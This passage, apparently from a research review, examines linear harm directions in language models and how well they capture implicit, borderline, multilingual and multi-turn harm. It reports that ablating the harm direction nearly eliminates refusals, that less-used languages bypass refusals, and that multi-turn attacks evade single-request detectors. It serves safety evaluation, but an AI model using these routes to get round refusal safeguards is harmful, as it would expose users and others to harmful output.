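A stricter test paired each harmful prompt with a harmless version that kept its sentence structure. The untrained network scored near chance on these pairs, and detection improved with training roughly as expected. When the harmless versions were also paraphrased, scores early in training rose again, so sentence structure as well as vocabulary can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

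After the model's final training stages, detection stayed high on the reworded prompts. This is good evidence that the later directions represent more than particular words. When used for steering, directions from the earliest checkpoints made the output incoherent or had no reliable effect on refusals, whereas those from about 100,000 training steps onwards changed refusals predictably.

But a reworded harmful request is still explicit. The experiment tests whether a direction responds to a harmful request after it is reworded. To detect implicit harm, the direction would also have to respond to harm that nobody has requested or stated. The seven directions also never merged into one. The direction for privacy violations stayed furthest from the general harm direction throughout training, and the one for hate speech was also relatively far from it.

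### What people rate as harmful

Implicit and borderline cases are also difficult because people disagree about them. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose 150 mostly borderline prompts and had 100 people in the United States each rate all of them for harmfulness from 0 to 100. On the eleven-level scale used to generate the prompts, 64% were at the three middle levels and 2% were at the two ends.

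They then tested how well the internal representations of Qwen3-4B (2025) accounted for the ratings. They averaged the final-layer hidden states over each prompt's tokens and applied PCA without using harm labels. The first 42 components contained 64% of the variance in the representations, and a linear regression on them accounted for about a third of the variation in the ratings (R² = 0.339). Choosing 70 components from a larger set of 119 raised R² only to 0.391.

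So the directions along which prompts vary most explained less than half of the variation in perceived harm. The exact figure is only a rough guide, partly because borderline prompts have a narrower range of harmfulness, which weakens any correlation. If the regression used individual ratings, disagreement among the raters would also have limited R². If it used one average per prompt, even 42 meaningless predictors would reach an R² of about 0.28 by chance, because there were only 150 prompts. The description doesn't make clear which it used. Li and colleagues don't report a test of the regression on new prompts, which would have shown how much of the fit was real.

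Raters may score explicit harm higher than implicit harm. In a separate regression on named features of the prompts, those such as child harm, self-harm and criminal activity predicted higher ratings, while psychological and social harm predicted lower ones after controlling for the other features. A subspace trained on such ratings would probably represent immediate physical danger better than a subtle insult. Raters also disagreed more about prompts at the middle and upper-middle levels of harm than about clearly harmless ones, and one fixed direction can only represent some average of their views.

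### Recovering what was removed

Research on gender debiasing showed early on that information can survive the removal of its most obvious direction. In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg examined word embeddings that had been debiased with methods including that of Bolukbasi and colleagues. Words with similar gender stereotypes were still close together, and a classifier trained on the debiased embeddings could recover a word's stereotype.

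For example, suppose the first coordinate is the he–she direction and the second is some other property correlated with the stereotype. If "nurse" is (−1, −0.8), "receptionist" is (−0.9, −1) and "captain" is (1, 0.9), then removing the first coordinate leaves −0.8, −1 and 0.9. Their signs still separate "nurse" and "receptionist" from "captain".

The same could happen with harm. Removing a direction for openly hateful words may leave in place the associations between groups and stereotypes that implicit insults rely on.

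### Other languages and longer conversations

Evidence also suggests that harm directions capture more than surface wording. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (all 2024) in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten widely used languages but only 43.9% in six less-used ones, including Khmer, Swahili and Yoruba. Refusals of harmless requests stayed low, at 9.8% in the less-used languages.

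A mean-difference direction computed from the ten widely used languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the other languages. AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages, including several in which the models usually failed to refuse. Since the languages share little vocabulary and use different scripts, the direction can't depend only on particular harmful words.

Harmful requests in the less-used languages tended to have smaller components along this direction, so a fixed threshold can miss them even if AUROC is unaffected. Suppose that harmful and harmless requests score 5 and 1 in English and 2.5 and −1 in Khmer. A threshold of 3 separates the two groups perfectly in English but misses every harmful request in Khmer, where a threshold of 1 would separate them perfectly. Choosing a new threshold from one or two examples of each kind often improved detection considerably.

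In the language study, the direction also affected behaviour. Removing it at the layer where removal worked best reduced refusals of harmful requests in the widely used languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. Adding it restored many, but not all, refusals in the less-used languages. In the image–question test, by contrast, removing the mean difference had little clear effect. Explicit requests and harmful combinations may depend on different mechanisms, but the studies also used different models and layers. The image study used the same range of layers for every method instead of choosing the most effective layer.

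Harm can also build up over a conversation in which each message looks innocent. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) examined such conversations in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Directions estimated from single requests only partly carried over to these conversations. They separated harmful from harmless conversations less consistently than directions estimated from the last turn of other conversations, especially in the earlier layers.

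Separation improved as the conversation went on. It was best when the model received the whole conversation, and it usually fell when the model received only the latest message. This suggests that the hidden states combine information across turns, which is encouraging for detecting implicit harm. But Husieva and Alvarez point out that later messages may state the harmful aim more openly. They didn't test whether changing these directions would change the model's output.

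The study generated conversations in three ways, and directions found from one type of conversation usually worked best on that type. Directions from different types had low to moderate cosine similarity. A defence fitted to one type could therefore miss another, even when both lead to similar harm.

Neither study fully addresses implicit harm. The requests in the language study were explicit, and the conversations may have become explicit by the end.

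### How to test for the gap

A useful test needs implicit examples that were not used to estimate the subspace, choose the number of directions or set a threshold. Lee and colleagues offer a practical way to build them for images and text. They kept a training example only if a model judged that the question was innocent without the image, that the image clearly showed what the example assumed, and that answering would be harmful given both. The first check rejected 3,244 of the 8,211 candidates because the wording already sounded harmful. For borderline text, it makes sense to have several people label each example and to keep all their labels when they disagree.

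The next step is to measure coverage on the difference between each harmful example and its harmless partner:

‖Pt‖² / ‖t‖²,  where t = h⁺ − h⁻

Using the differences within each pair keeps topic from dominating the result. Coverage has to be reported separately for explicit and implicit examples. In the example with 95 explicit and five implicit pairs, coverage is 95% overall but zero for the implicit pairs. New explicit examples from the same source provide a fair comparison, and a random subspace of the same size gives a baseline.

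When harm depends on a combination of an image and a question, a subspace can cover most of the mean difference between harmful and harmless inputs yet miss the effect of the combination. Suppose the image changes the hidden state by (1, 0, 0), the question changes it by (0, 1, 0), and their interaction adds (0, 0, 0.5). With the five harmless inputs weighted as in the image–question study, the mean difference is (0.6, 0.6, 0.5). A subspace along (1, 1, 0) covers 0.72/0.97, or 74%, of that vector's squared length but none of the interaction. Detecting this requires comparing all four cells (neither the image nor the question, each alone, and both together).

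Even good coverage doesn't show that an intervention makes the output safer. Full projection removal guarantees a score of zero along the removed directions, so that score is no evidence of what the model will write or draw.

The judge of the outputs must be able to recognise the harm. A classifier trained on rude language could miss the same implicit insults that the subspace misses. In the image–question study, the judge received the image and a written description of the danger, so it didn't have to infer the danger. The evaluation should also include the harmless cells, to measure selectivity, and repeat the removal with random and high-variance directions. Detecting an improvement of a few percentage points would take several hundred questions, because with 80, a single changed answer moves the safety rate by 1.25 points.
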